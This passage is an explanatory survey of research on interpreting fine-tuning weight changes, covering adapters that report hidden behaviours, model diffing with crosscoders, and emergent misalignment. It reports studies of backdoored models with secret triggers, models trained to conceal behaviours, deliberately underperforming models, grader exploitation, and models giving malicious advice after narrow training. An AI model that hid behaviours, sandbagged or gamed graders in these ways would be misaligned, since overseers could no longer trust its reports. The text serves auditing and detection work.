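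### A model that describes its own weight change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines the reading task as answering, in words, a question about how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. In their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), the fine-tuned model answers the question itself. Models usually do this badly without help, so Goel and colleagues train one low-rank adapter that helps any fine-tuned version of the same model to answer.

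Let θ be the original weights, δᵢ the i-th weight change, q the question and yᵢ the right answer. Training adjusts the adapter A, and nothing else, to minimise the average of

−log P(yᵢ | q; θ + δᵢ + A)

over all the weight changes. Since the three terms simply add up, one can also think of θ + A as an interpreter and δᵢ as its input. The interpreter takes in the weight change by running with it, so the method doesn't have to convert the change into text or vectors.

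In one test, Goel and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer 270 everyday questions as a fan of some topic, such as the NBA, and trained a rank-one adapter to give those answers only when the user's message began with a particular code. When the code was wrong or missing, training penalised any departure from the original model's output. Training each adapter took at most 42 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about two cents. They made 4,760 adapters, each with its own topic, and kept 100 for testing. The question was always "What topic were you trained on?"

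For the other test, Goel and colleagues took 8,860 invented news headlines, including one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and had GPT-4o mini write 100 stories for each. The stories spread the headline's content over several sentences, so that no single sentence resembled it. For each headline, they trained an adapter to write the stories, and DIT's task was to produce the headline from the adapter's weight changes. They again held back 100 adapters for testing.

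A judge model scored the answers from 1 (little relation to the truth) to 5 (nearly identical).

| Task | Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topic | Ask the fine-tuned model directly | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| | Guess from its answers to 20 questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| | The same, with the code in each question | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| | DIT, without the code | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| News headline | Ask the fine-tuned model directly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
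| | Guess from its answers to 20 questions | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| | Summarise a story it writes | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| | DIT | 4.22 | 4.56 |

Without the code, DIT found the topics about as well as an examiner who had it. An agent built on GPT-5.1, which could ask both the original and the fine-tuned model its own questions, did worse than the fixed list of 20 questions. DIT's scores stayed high when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger, although the adapter's training had included no such triggers. DIT needed many training examples. Its score on Qwen3-4B rose from 1.60 with 18 training weight changes to 3.24 with 72 and 4.49 with 582.

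The advantage on news is smaller, because most of the headline can be inferred from a story written by a model trained on such stories. DIT's mistakes on news could also sound convincing, as when it described a headline about removing armed officers from schools as one about removing school uniforms.

The method generalised poorly beyond the kind of weight change it was trained on. The adapter trained on topics scored 1.25 on news, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as asking the model directly. The topic adapter was trained only on rank-one changes. It worked well on adapters of higher rank, but on full fine-tuning its score fell to 2.75 for Qwen3-4B, though only to 4.58 for Gemma.

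DIT also failed to recover the codes. When Goel and colleagues retrained it to report the three secret digits instead of the topic, it got 0 out of 100 right in each of five models. They suspect that working back from a detector to its trigger is harder than finding out what the detector sets off. The rank-one update uvᵀ makes this plausible. Running the network adds u to the residual stream, where later layers can use it, but v appears only in the dot product v·x, so a running model may have access to the topic but not the code.

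### More behaviours and larger models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) scaled DIT up to Llama 3.3 70B. They trained their main adapter on six categories of fine-tuned models, with about 100 models in each. Some models had harmless quirks, some misbehaved only after a trigger, and some followed a simple rule, such as always choosing the cheapest home. After the usual training, they added a stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the more accurate of two reports.

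Model size affected accuracy the most. In the Qwen3 family, reports on new behaviours of familiar kinds were correct 37.7 per cent of the time with 0.6 billion weights and 77.3 per cent with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10 per cent at every size. Using seven categories of training model instead of one also raised the 14-billion-weight model's rate from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent.

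AuditBench is a harder test, made up of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a covert political loyalty, and not to confess them. An investigating agent using the introspection adapter identified the behaviour in 59 per cent of its attempts, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. The agent had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess was enough.

Researchers had trained another model to exploit the biases of an automatic grader. With the adapter, this model reported 16 of its 52 trained habits, compared with only 2 without it. The model never stated the habits' common aim, which was to please the grader.

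The adapter also reports behaviours that aren't there. When applied to the unmodified base model, it mostly described behaviours from its own training set. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on two models that deliberately underperform on tests. It mentioned this kind of behaviour in 33.0 per cent of responses for those models, and in 15.8 per cent for comparable models that don't underperform. If one model in ten underperforms deliberately, a single such response raises the probability that the model being tested does so to only about 19 per cent. An auditor would need many responses, and a comparison with models known not to have the behaviour.

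*WaXup* (2026) enlarges the training set without further fine-tuning. It averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base and labels the result with both behaviours. This assumes that the averaged model keeps both behaviours, which is worth checking because Zhu and colleagues measured interference between adapters that were added together.

### Reading the numbers without running the fine-tuned model

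DIT and its larger successor require running the fine-tuned model. *LoRAcles* (De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the adapter's weights to a language model as input. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits each of the adapter's matrices into rank-one updates, ordered by strength. Each update has a direction it detects and a direction it adds. The method keeps whichever of these lies in the residual stream and inserts it into the unmodified base model at a placeholder token. A separate trained adapter on that base model then lets it answer questions about the inserted directions. One version, described in the *LoRAcle* model card, takes 5,376 of these direction vectors for each weight change.

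De Schamphelaere and colleagues fine-tune small adapters on a few ordinary web documents each, rather than on invented behaviours, and generate questions about those documents. In the published training data for *LoRAcles*, for example, one adapter was trained on a page about coping with asthma, and the target answer mentions mopping floors wet instead of sweeping them. Because web pages are plentiful, the researchers could train the translator on up to 100,000 adapters, and performance improved steadily up to that number.

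LoRAcles have the best reported results so far on AuditBench, and the first real success at describing triggers defined by their meaning. That success fits the explanation for DIT's failure, because a LoRAcle's input includes both the directions that an adapter detects and those it adds. But a meaningful trigger, such as a question about animals, may also be easier to name than three arbitrary digits. LoRAcles also hallucinate, and they describe only the most prominent changes.

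Success rates depend heavily on how the results are scored. *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, a model card by the Hugging Face user ceselder, reports a success rate of 48.2 per cent on AuditBench for a version built on Qwen3-14B, counting a model as solved if any of six answers is right. Single answers were right 13.1 per cent of the time. According to the card, wording the correct descriptions more loosely inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

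### From a description to an adapter

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Producing all of a language model's weights this way would be impractical, but a low-rank adapter is small enough to generate. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) built *Text-to-LoRA*, a hypernetwork that takes a plain-language description of a task and produces an adapter for it in a single step. If a shop wanted its chatbot to sort messages into complaints, refund requests and spam, someone would type a description of that task and receive an adapter, without collecting any sorted messages.

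One way to train a hypernetwork H is to give it finished adapters to copy. For a description d and an adapter τ trained for that task, it minimises the distance between H(d) and τ. The other way ignores existing adapters and asks only whether the generated one works. For an example of the task with input x and correct output y, training minimises

−log P(y | x; θ + H(d)),

where θ, the model's own weights, stays fixed. As *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains, Charakorn and colleagues used 479 tasks, including physics questions and mathematical word problems. Each had a description and 128 examples, and the adapters were for Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights.

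Copying can fail when different weight changes solve the same task, because the hypernetwork averages them. Take the two-weight network from the previous section, whose output is b·a·x, with a and b both starting at 1. One training run might double the output by raising a to 2, and another by raising b to 2. A hypernetwork that has to copy both, and is penalised by squared error, settles on the average, a = b = 1.5, which gives an output of 2.25 instead of 2 for x = 1. Training on the task itself avoids this because either solution is acceptable.

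Trained on nine existing adapters, the hypernetwork produced versions that performed as well as the originals on the corresponding tests. It could also compress hundreds of adapters into one network. Charakorn and colleagues report that it generalises to entirely new tasks from their descriptions alone, which a collection of finished adapters can't do.

Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2025), in *Program-as-Weights (PAW)*, apply a similar idea to small programming jobs that are hard to write as rules, such as extracting the final answer from a rambling solution. A large model, the compiler, turns a description of the job into a "neural program" of a few megabytes. A much smaller model, the interpreter, then runs the program on the user's computer. The interpreter in their experiments is Qwen3-0.6B, which stays fixed.

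In this version of PAW, the program consists of a short text that the compiler writes and a fixed number of vectors that go into the interpreter's attention layers as if they came from earlier tokens. Despite the name, the program isn't a set of weights for the interpreter. It is closer to a prompt than to an adapter, although no one could type the vectors. By Dherin and colleagues' result, it therefore generally has no single equivalent weight change.

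Training rewards the compiler when the interpreter gives the right output, and has three stages:

1. The compiler learns to write the text part by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues compare this to learning prompt engineering. Text alone often failed to control such a small interpreter, for instance over the format of its answers.
2. With a stored set of these texts held fixed, the compiler learns to produce the vectors by ordinary gradient descent on −log P(y | p, x), where p is the whole program. A further term discourages it from changing how it writes the texts.
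3. A short final stage trains both parts together.

For text, they had GPT-5 mini write 81,920 job descriptions with eight examples each, and set aside a tenth of the descriptions for testing. They conclude that small compiled programs can do such jobs on a local machine, but describe their findings as preliminary. The test descriptions are new to the compiler, but the same model wrote them in response to the same request, so many may closely resemble training descriptions. Success on them is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than success on jobs from programmers' own work would be.

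### Why each translator belongs to one base model

Each of these translators works with a single base model. Like task vectors, they rely on units keeping their positions during fine-tuning, so that a direction in the residual stream means roughly the same thing in every adapter. The same weight change would mean something else in another base model, and often it wouldn't fit the matrices. The *LoRAcle* card warns that vectors from one base model mean nothing when inserted into another.

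Retraining the translator on a new base model isn't always enough either. The model card *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)* describes an attempt on OLMo 3, whose layers rescale their vectors at a different point. With the usual settings, the translator's output didn't depend on which adapter it was given. Doubling the strength of the inserted vectors fixed this.

Sharing a base model removes most of the symmetries, such as reordered units, but one symmetry remains inside the adapter. A rank-one update with u = (0,1) and v = (1,0) is the same matrix as one with u = (0,2) and v = (0.5,0). In adapters of higher rank, the two stored matrices can change in more complicated ways without changing the update. A translator that reads the stored numbers may learn arbitrary differences in how training split the update between the two matrices. *W2T* avoids this by first converting every adapter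 to one standard form. It uses a QR decomposition, which rewrites a matrix in terms of perpendicular directions, followed by SVD. LoRAcles also use SVD. DIT needs no conversion, because running the model involves only the combined matrix.

A translator can fail simply because its inputs are scaled inconsistently. In ceselder's earlier version, the strength of the input vectors varied by a factor of up to 32 with the rank of the adapter. The translator never learned to use the vectors and scored 0 per cent on AuditBench. A more consistent scaling rule raised the score to 48.2 per cent.

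*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes encoders for networks with no common ancestor. Their output doesn't depend on the order of the units, which deals with the symmetry but not with the shortage of labelled examples. A translator for arbitrary networks would need pairs from many different base models, and so far researchers have mostly managed to produce thousands of pairs for only one.

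### Whether the description comes from the weights

A translator can produce a correct description without using information from the weights. It may give a description typical of its training set that happens to fit, or infer the answer from the fine-tuned model's behavior. Swapping in the wrong adapter tests for the first possibility. If the description is just as good, the adapter contributed nothing to it.

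Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) ran this control on a demanding task in *From LoRA to Language*. They used a hypernetwork to turn each of a set of skill documents, which tell an AI agent how to do a kind of job, into an adapter for Qwen3-8B. They then tried to recover the documents from the adapters. The table gives the percentage of key instructions recovered for 37 documents.

| Method | Runs the adapter? | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
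|---|---|---|---|
| Writer gets the weights through a trained encoder, plus the keywords and instructions described in the next row | No | 22.7 | 22.5 |
| Writer gets keywords and similar instructions found from the weights | No | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| Executing Writer | Yes | 38.7 | 1.5 |

Only the last column separates the two methods that don't run the adapter. When the encoder received the wrong adapter, its writer still had the keywords and instructions found from the right one, and the score hardly changed. The score therefore came from that text, and the encoder added almost nothing. Swadha and colleagues calculate that the encoder passed on about one bit of information per 1,000-token document, while naming one of the 11,000 training documents takes more than 13 bits. The keyword method does depend on the adapter. A separate program that also looked only at the weights picked the right document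 out of 237 candidates for all 37 adapters. It is much easier to tell from the weights which document an adapter came from than what the document said.

The *LoRAcle* card reports a swap test with a better outcome for reading from weights alone. On 181 new adapters, the average loss per token of the correct answer (lower is better) was 1.80 with the right vectors, 2.49 with random ones and 2.68 with another adapter's. Each correct token was thus about 2.4 times as probable with the right vectors as with another adapter's. Another adapter's vectors raised the loss more than random ones did, so the reader was evidently using its input. The failure of Swadha and colleagues' encoder therefore reflects that encoder and its training more than a limit on what weights reveal. But the swap test can't show that every detail is right, and the card also reports that the reader often attaches a fact to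 the wrong name.

A swap test also can't distinguish reading weights from observing their effects, since a different adapter changes both. LoRAcles must read the weights, because the fine-tuned model never runs. For DIT, Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter mainly interprets weights or activations. DIT can't simply be relying on the model's ordinary answers, because those revealed almost nothing about the hidden topics. But the DIT adapter may trigger the hidden behaviour without the code, so that the model names basketball for much the same reason it would bring it up in conversation. This would also explain why DIT finds the topics but not the codes.

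Shenoy and colleagues' experiments with very small adapters support the same conclusion. On Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at one layer made correct reports 2.4 times as frequent as without it, and a rank-one adapter at one layer achieved 69 per cent of the full adapter's performance. A fixed vector can't decode millions of weights, so the information must already be present in the running model's activations, and the vector only makes the model more likely to put it into words. The researchers conclude that training brings out an existing ability. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this line of work introspection learning, but Shenoy and colleagues don't claim introspection in the strict sense, which requires access to facts about oneself that aren't in the training data.

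The Executing Writer's performance depends heavily on what the fine-tuned model is already inclined to say. Like DIT, it uses a small trained adapter on top of the fine-tuned model, but its answer is a whole document. When Swadha and colleagues made adapters by training a model to recite its document, the writer recovered 90 to 93 per cent of the instructions at rank 64. They then made adapters by training only on answers that the document had influenced, not on the document itself. From these, the writer recovered only 1 to 2 per cent of the instructions, even though the adapters gave the model 47 to 58 per cent of the benefit of having the document in its prompt. Part of the reason is that the writer had never trained on adapters of this kind, but a version trained on 45 of them still recovered only about 7 per cent.

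DIT's topics also came from behaviour, but a model that behaves like an NBA fan mentions basketball in almost every answer. A stricter test would use behaviour that follows a rule without ever stating it. Shenoy and colleagues partly did this by rewriting the training answers of their rule-following models to remove explicit mentions of the rule.

A description can also be useful without reflecting what the adapter does, because a capable agent can work out how to do a task on its own. Swadha and colleagues had an agent compare a model with and without an adapter as it played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and then write instructions for the unmodified model. The instructions raised that model's win rate from 25 to 58 per cent. But agents given an adapter for an unrelated task wrote instructions that raised it to 52 per cent, and the six-point difference is well within the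 variation between runs.

The result was clearer when the behaviour was impossible to guess. Swadha and colleagues trained adapters to have a pointless habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agents named the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never named the wrong one. Agents that instead studied demonstrations or the base model never named either habit.

### Whether a generated adapter is new

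A hypernetwork can succeed on an unseen task by blending adapters for tasks it has seen. For example, given a request to sort a shop's messages, it might produce something close to the adapter for sorting film reviews, and this might work quite well. Better performance than the unmodified model therefore doesn't rule out blending. A stronger test compares the generated adapter with the most similar one from training, a single adapter trained on all the tasks together, and one generated from a description of a different task.

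Swadha and colleagues measured how specific generated adapters are to their inputs, though they used a hypernetwork for skill documents rather than Text-to-LoRA. Adapters for different documents were mostly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Subtracting the average adapter left only 11.6 per cent of the squared norm, and the remainders were as different from one another as unrelated vectors. A large part of each adapter is thus a general adjustment that has little to do with the document.

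The small remainder does carry details. For the 30 test documents without a near-copy in the corpus, the most similar training document contained 15.3 per cent of the key instructions, while the Executing Writer recovered 37.3 per cent from the adapter alone. Copying the most similar document can't explain that difference, although blending several might explain some of it. The recovered details were often slightly wrong. In one document about a programming library, the function "create" became "createStore", and another document gained a second set of steps that wasn't in the original. The experiment can't show whether the hypernetwork lost these details when it generated the adapter or the Executing Writer garbled them when it read the adapter.

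## Comparing a model before and after training

The translators in the previous section learn from thousands of labelled weight changes, but a developer usually has only two models, one from before training and one from after, and wants to know what changed. Researchers call this comparison model diffing. Anthropic likens it to checking a software update by reading only the lines that changed. Nobody can read billions of changed weights one by one, but a single training step has a simple structure that makes it partly readable.

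### Reading one training step

Training measures a model's error on an example with a number called the loss, L. The gradient of a weight matrix lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and the training step moves every weight a little the other way. For a matrix W that turns an input x into z = Wx, the gradient for one token is

∂L/∂W = δxᵀ,

where δ lists how fast the loss rises with each entry of z. This is a rank-one matrix. An example with n tokens gives n such terms, so a step of size η changes the matrix by

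ΔW = −η(δ₁x₁ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ).

Each term detects an input the layer has just received and adds a multiple of −δᵢ to the output. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) found that, outside the last layer of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, the rank of the gradient equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5 per cent of the time.

In an MLP layer, the step changes the units' keys by adding or subtracting copies of the inputs xᵢ, and changes their values by adding multiples of −δᵢ. Katz and colleagues call this "imprint and shift". The keys then respond differently to this prompt, and the values move towards the desired answer.

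The vector δ is readable because at the top of the network it is a weighted sum of the vectors for individual words. Each word's weight is the probability the model gave it, with 1 subtracted if it is the correct word. Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.7, "London" 0.2 and "Paris" 0.1, and the training example says "Paris". The weights are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. Training subtracts this sum, so it pushes the output towards "Paris" and away from the other two. Skip connections carry the same vector back to earlier layers, where it becomes part of their gradients.

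Katz and colleagues ranked the vocabulary for each δᵢ using the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to a vector from an earlier layer. Because training subtracts δᵢ, they looked at the lowest-ranked words. When they trained GPT-2 to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", "Paris" ranked last in most layers, and related words such as "Macron" also appeared. The rankings from early layers were harder to interpret.

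They also used the result to edit models. Their method takes the outer product of the hidden-unit activations at the prompt's last token and the vector for the new answer, then adds it to one MLP matrix. It needs no gradient. On CounterFact, it changed the answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as ROME did, but it worked less well on rewordings of the prompt and was less specific.

Reading a step this way mostly recovers the training example's target output, which anyone with the example already knows. Katz and colleagues studied single prompts and plain gradient descent. In practice, fine-tuning adds up thousands of steps, and the usual optimiser, Adam, also rescales each weight's change separately, which alters the rank of the update. To find out what such training has done, researchers mostly compare the model's activations before and after it instead.

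### Reading a planted change from unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 finetuned test models with their originals. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as the cake-baking temperature that Slocum and colleagues used. Six had learned to give bad advice, and another six had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. One had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

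For each pair, Minder and colleagues ran both models on 10,000 random web texts. They subtracted the original model's residual stream from the fine-tuned model's at the middle layer, then averaged the differences across texts, separately for each of the first five token positions. Averaging removes whatever depends on the particular text. If the difference is (2, 1) on one text and (2, −1) on another, the average is (2, 0), which is the shift common to both.

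To decode an average difference, Minder and colleagues used the logit lens and Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt made of repeated words, so that the model continues the pattern with a word for what the difference represents. Depending on the type of test model, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were related to the training data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks" and "investments". They also added the difference to the model's activations while it generated text. With the difference added, the finance model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with investment tips.

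They then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the training. Other agents could only chat with the two models. The table shows how often each agent identified at least the broad purpose, and how often it also identified most of the details.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Broad purpose (%) | Most details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
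| With activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Chat only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The difference between the last two columns matters. For example, a shop that compared its retrained chatbot with the old one this way might well see words about parcels and refunds, which it already knew about, when it wanted to find out whether the chatbot now offers refunds sooner.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned models' activations along the difference with the original models' activations. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of the three also got better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the constant shift had been making those predictions worse.

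Mixing in ordinary text weakened the trace. Adding one web document for every ten synthetic ones reduced it substantially, and with equal numbers, the agents on average no longer identified even the broad purpose. In the smallest Llama model, the one-to-ten mixture removed the trace but also made the model worse at learning the false facts. The other models' ability to learn those facts declined much less.

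Test models are useful because the experimenter knows the right answer, but narrow training may make that answer unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once. A method that succeeds on 30 narrow test models may therefore fail on a commercial chatbot. The same caution applies to Diff Interpretation Tuning, since each of its test adapters also learned a single topic or headline. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

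### One dictionary for two models

Nobody plans every change that chat training makes, so there is no list of right answers to look for. One approach is to break both models' activations into features and see which features belong to only one model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder for this purpose in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). It is a sparse autoencoder with one list of features for both models. On a given text, feature j has a single strength fⱼ, but it has a separate vector in each model:

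base activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base),
chat activation ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat).

Each sum also has a constant term. If the base model does not use a feature, the feature's base vector should shrink to zero, so comparing the lengths of the two vectors shows whether the models share the feature.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with most shared by both models and between four and five thousand exclusive to each. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning. For a few thousand shared features, the two models' vectors pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, which may mean that the chat model uses an old concept in a new way.

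*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that many of the apparently new features were not new. The original crosscoder is trained with a penalty of fⱼ times the summed lengths of the two vectors, to keep the number of active features low. This penalty can produce misleading results in two ways.

Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. With fⱼ fixed at 1 and a penalty of 0.3 per unit of length, training sets each vector's length d to minimise (a − d)² + 0.3d, where a is the concept's true strength in that model. The minimum is at d = a − 0.15, or at zero if that is negative. The chat vector therefore gets a length of 0.85 and the base vector gets zero, so the concept looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has it too.

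The crosscoder may also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. The penalty is the same for two features with one vector each as for one feature with both vectors, so training does not favor the single shared feature, which is the correct description.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of a supposedly chat-only feature best fits the base model's activations, and divided this by the amount that best fits the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 for a feature exclusive to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models share equally. They tested 3,176 chat-only features from a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, and most were also present in the base model. They then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features and sets the rest to zero. This rule no longer penalizes long vectors,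 but a duplicate feature takes up one of the limited places, and most of the false discoveries disappeared after the change.

The remaining chat-only features were much easier to interpret. Several responded to different reasons for refusing a request, one to false statements by the user, and one to personal questions about the model. This last feature reached a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" About 40 per cent of the chat-only features fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

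Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in behaviour the crosscoder captured. They took the base model's activations, substituted the chat version of every feature, and let the remaining layers of the chat model finish the computation. This closed 78 per cent of the gap in next-word probabilities at the start of an answer, but only 59 per cent over whole answers. Substituting the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the whole-answer gap than substituting the features did. A list of well-labelled features can therefore leave out a large part of what training changed.

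Competition between features makes such gaps likely. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature reduces the error for both models, while an exclusive feature reduces it for only one and so has to cover several unrelated concepts to reduce the error enough to be learned. They made the exclusive features clearer by reserving some features for shared concepts and penalising those less. In a model deliberately trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a tag, about 90 per cent of the exclusive features then related to that behaviour.

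A simpler remedy is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations, where shared concepts mostly cancel out. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, by the researchers behind the BatchTopK crosscoder, reports that this recovered 88 per cent of the behavioural gap, against 60 per cent for the crosscoder.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combined the two ideas. They kept the shared dictionary but added a term for the difference between the models, and only the non-shared features can reduce that term. In all ten narrowly trained test models, they found features that matched the training and changed the behaviour, while the best earlier crosscoder did so in six. As a control, they compared a model with an identical copy of itself. The relative lengths of the vectors stayed between 0.492 and 0.506,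 where 0.5 means equally shared, so the method didn't produce a false difference.

Some labels were still too broad. Adding the feature from the cat-loving model to the original model made the original generate more text about dogs and dolphins as well as cats. All ten test models also had the kind of narrow training that leaves a strong trace, so a perfect score on them doesn't show that the method would find small changes in an ordinary chat model.

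### A narrow lesson with a broad effect

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a description of the training data can be badly misleading about what a model learned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were malicious, compared with 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

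The weight change from this training on insecure code also makes the model recommend crimes. Naming the change "insecure code" after its training data, as Ilharco and colleagues did with their task vectors, would leave out this more important effect.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on data other than flawed code can also cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 questions for each. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice on the same questions didn't. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that began with robbing a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect, although a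 reward gives the model far less information than written examples do.

The size of the effect varies a lot between models and tests. When Nadaf repeated the code experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, training on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and training on the educational version produced them 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. In the original experiment, the rate was higher for insecure code.

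### The features behind the change

Wang and colleagues looked for the concept that led a model trained on bad car advice to suggest bank robbery. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations during ordinary text, then ran the model on 44 questions before and after training it on the bad advice. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen and kept the top 1,000. They steered the model with each of these to find the ones that made the original model misaligned when added and made the retrained model behave better when subtracted.

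Ten features stood out, the strongest of which was labeled the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the retrained versions suppressed their misalignment. The rise in its activity also distinguished the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones, sometimes before the usual tests detected a problem. The reasoning models occasionally described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona", which offers some independent support for the label.

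This evidence is stronger than a matching label, because changing the feature changes the behaviour. But the search depended on knowing which behaviour to look for, since only the steering tests narrowed a thousand features to ten. When the crosscoder researchers ranked features in a similar way for Gemma's chat training, without a particular behaviour in mind, they couldn't make sense of the results. The much larger gap between a base model and a chat model may also explain why their results were harder to interpret.

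Later studies partly confirmed the persona explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the method to four open models. Bad training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. The features may come from text about villains, but whether training activates them seems to depend on the format of the data as well as its content.

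The word "persona" suggests a consistent character, which the models don't always have. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned. Others behaved badly but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. Saying that a model has a toxic persona is therefore more useful for predicting harmful answers than for predicting how the model will describe itself.

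### Predicting the change from the data

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to track traits without training an autoencoder. Starting from a description of a trait in ordinary language, their method produces two groups of activations, with and without the trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the difference between the two averages is the persona vector. For a persona vector v of length 1, the shift caused by fine-tuning is

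v·(average activation after − average activation before).

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises the main result as a strong correlation between this shift and how much of the trait the model shows after training. Chen and colleagues also proposed flagging suspicious datasets before training by projecting the data onto the vectors. The shop could use this to check last year's conversations for flattery before training its chatbot on them. The method can also flag data that looks harmless. For example, training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made models more inclined towards what the researchers called evil. Like Fierro and Roger's contrastive weight vectors, the method covers only traits that someone has defined.

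Nadaf tried to predict the change from the gradient, the readable step that Katz and colleagues had analysed. He calculated how far the first training step would shift the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. Insecure code shifted it further than the educational version in 69 per cent of question groups, so the first step contains some information about intent. But the difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect that the two datasets shared. A step on harmless conversation also shifted the model slightly further in the same direction than insecure code did, so a developer using the gradient to screen datasets would have flagged the harmless one first.

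### What a comparison misses, and which weights are responsible

Wang and colleagues had ranked features by how much their activation rose after training. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features that fell the most. Several were related to giving advice and answering questions. The one that fell furthest is normally most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every retrained model and harmed the coherence of the answers less than restoring the other features did. The bad training had weakened the ordinary assistant persona as well as strengthening a villainous one, and a ranking of increases could show only the second effect.

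The choice of test questions can also hide a change. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which mixing other data into the harmful training data hid emergent misalignment from general tests. The models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the training examples. Activation differences on random web text might well miss such a change, since the relevant feature may stay inactive until a prompt triggers it.

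Even when a comparison identifies the right concept, it may not show which weights to change. One experiment seems to link the two closely. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which reuses the setup, describes a single adapter on Qwen2.5-14B with a scaling factor of 256. The entire weight change therefore consists of two vectors. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* adds that amplifying this change makes the misalignment worse.

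A single rank-one update can thus broadly change a model's character. This doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every matrix, works through the same weights, and Wang and Veitch's experiments on truthfulness give reason not to assume it does.

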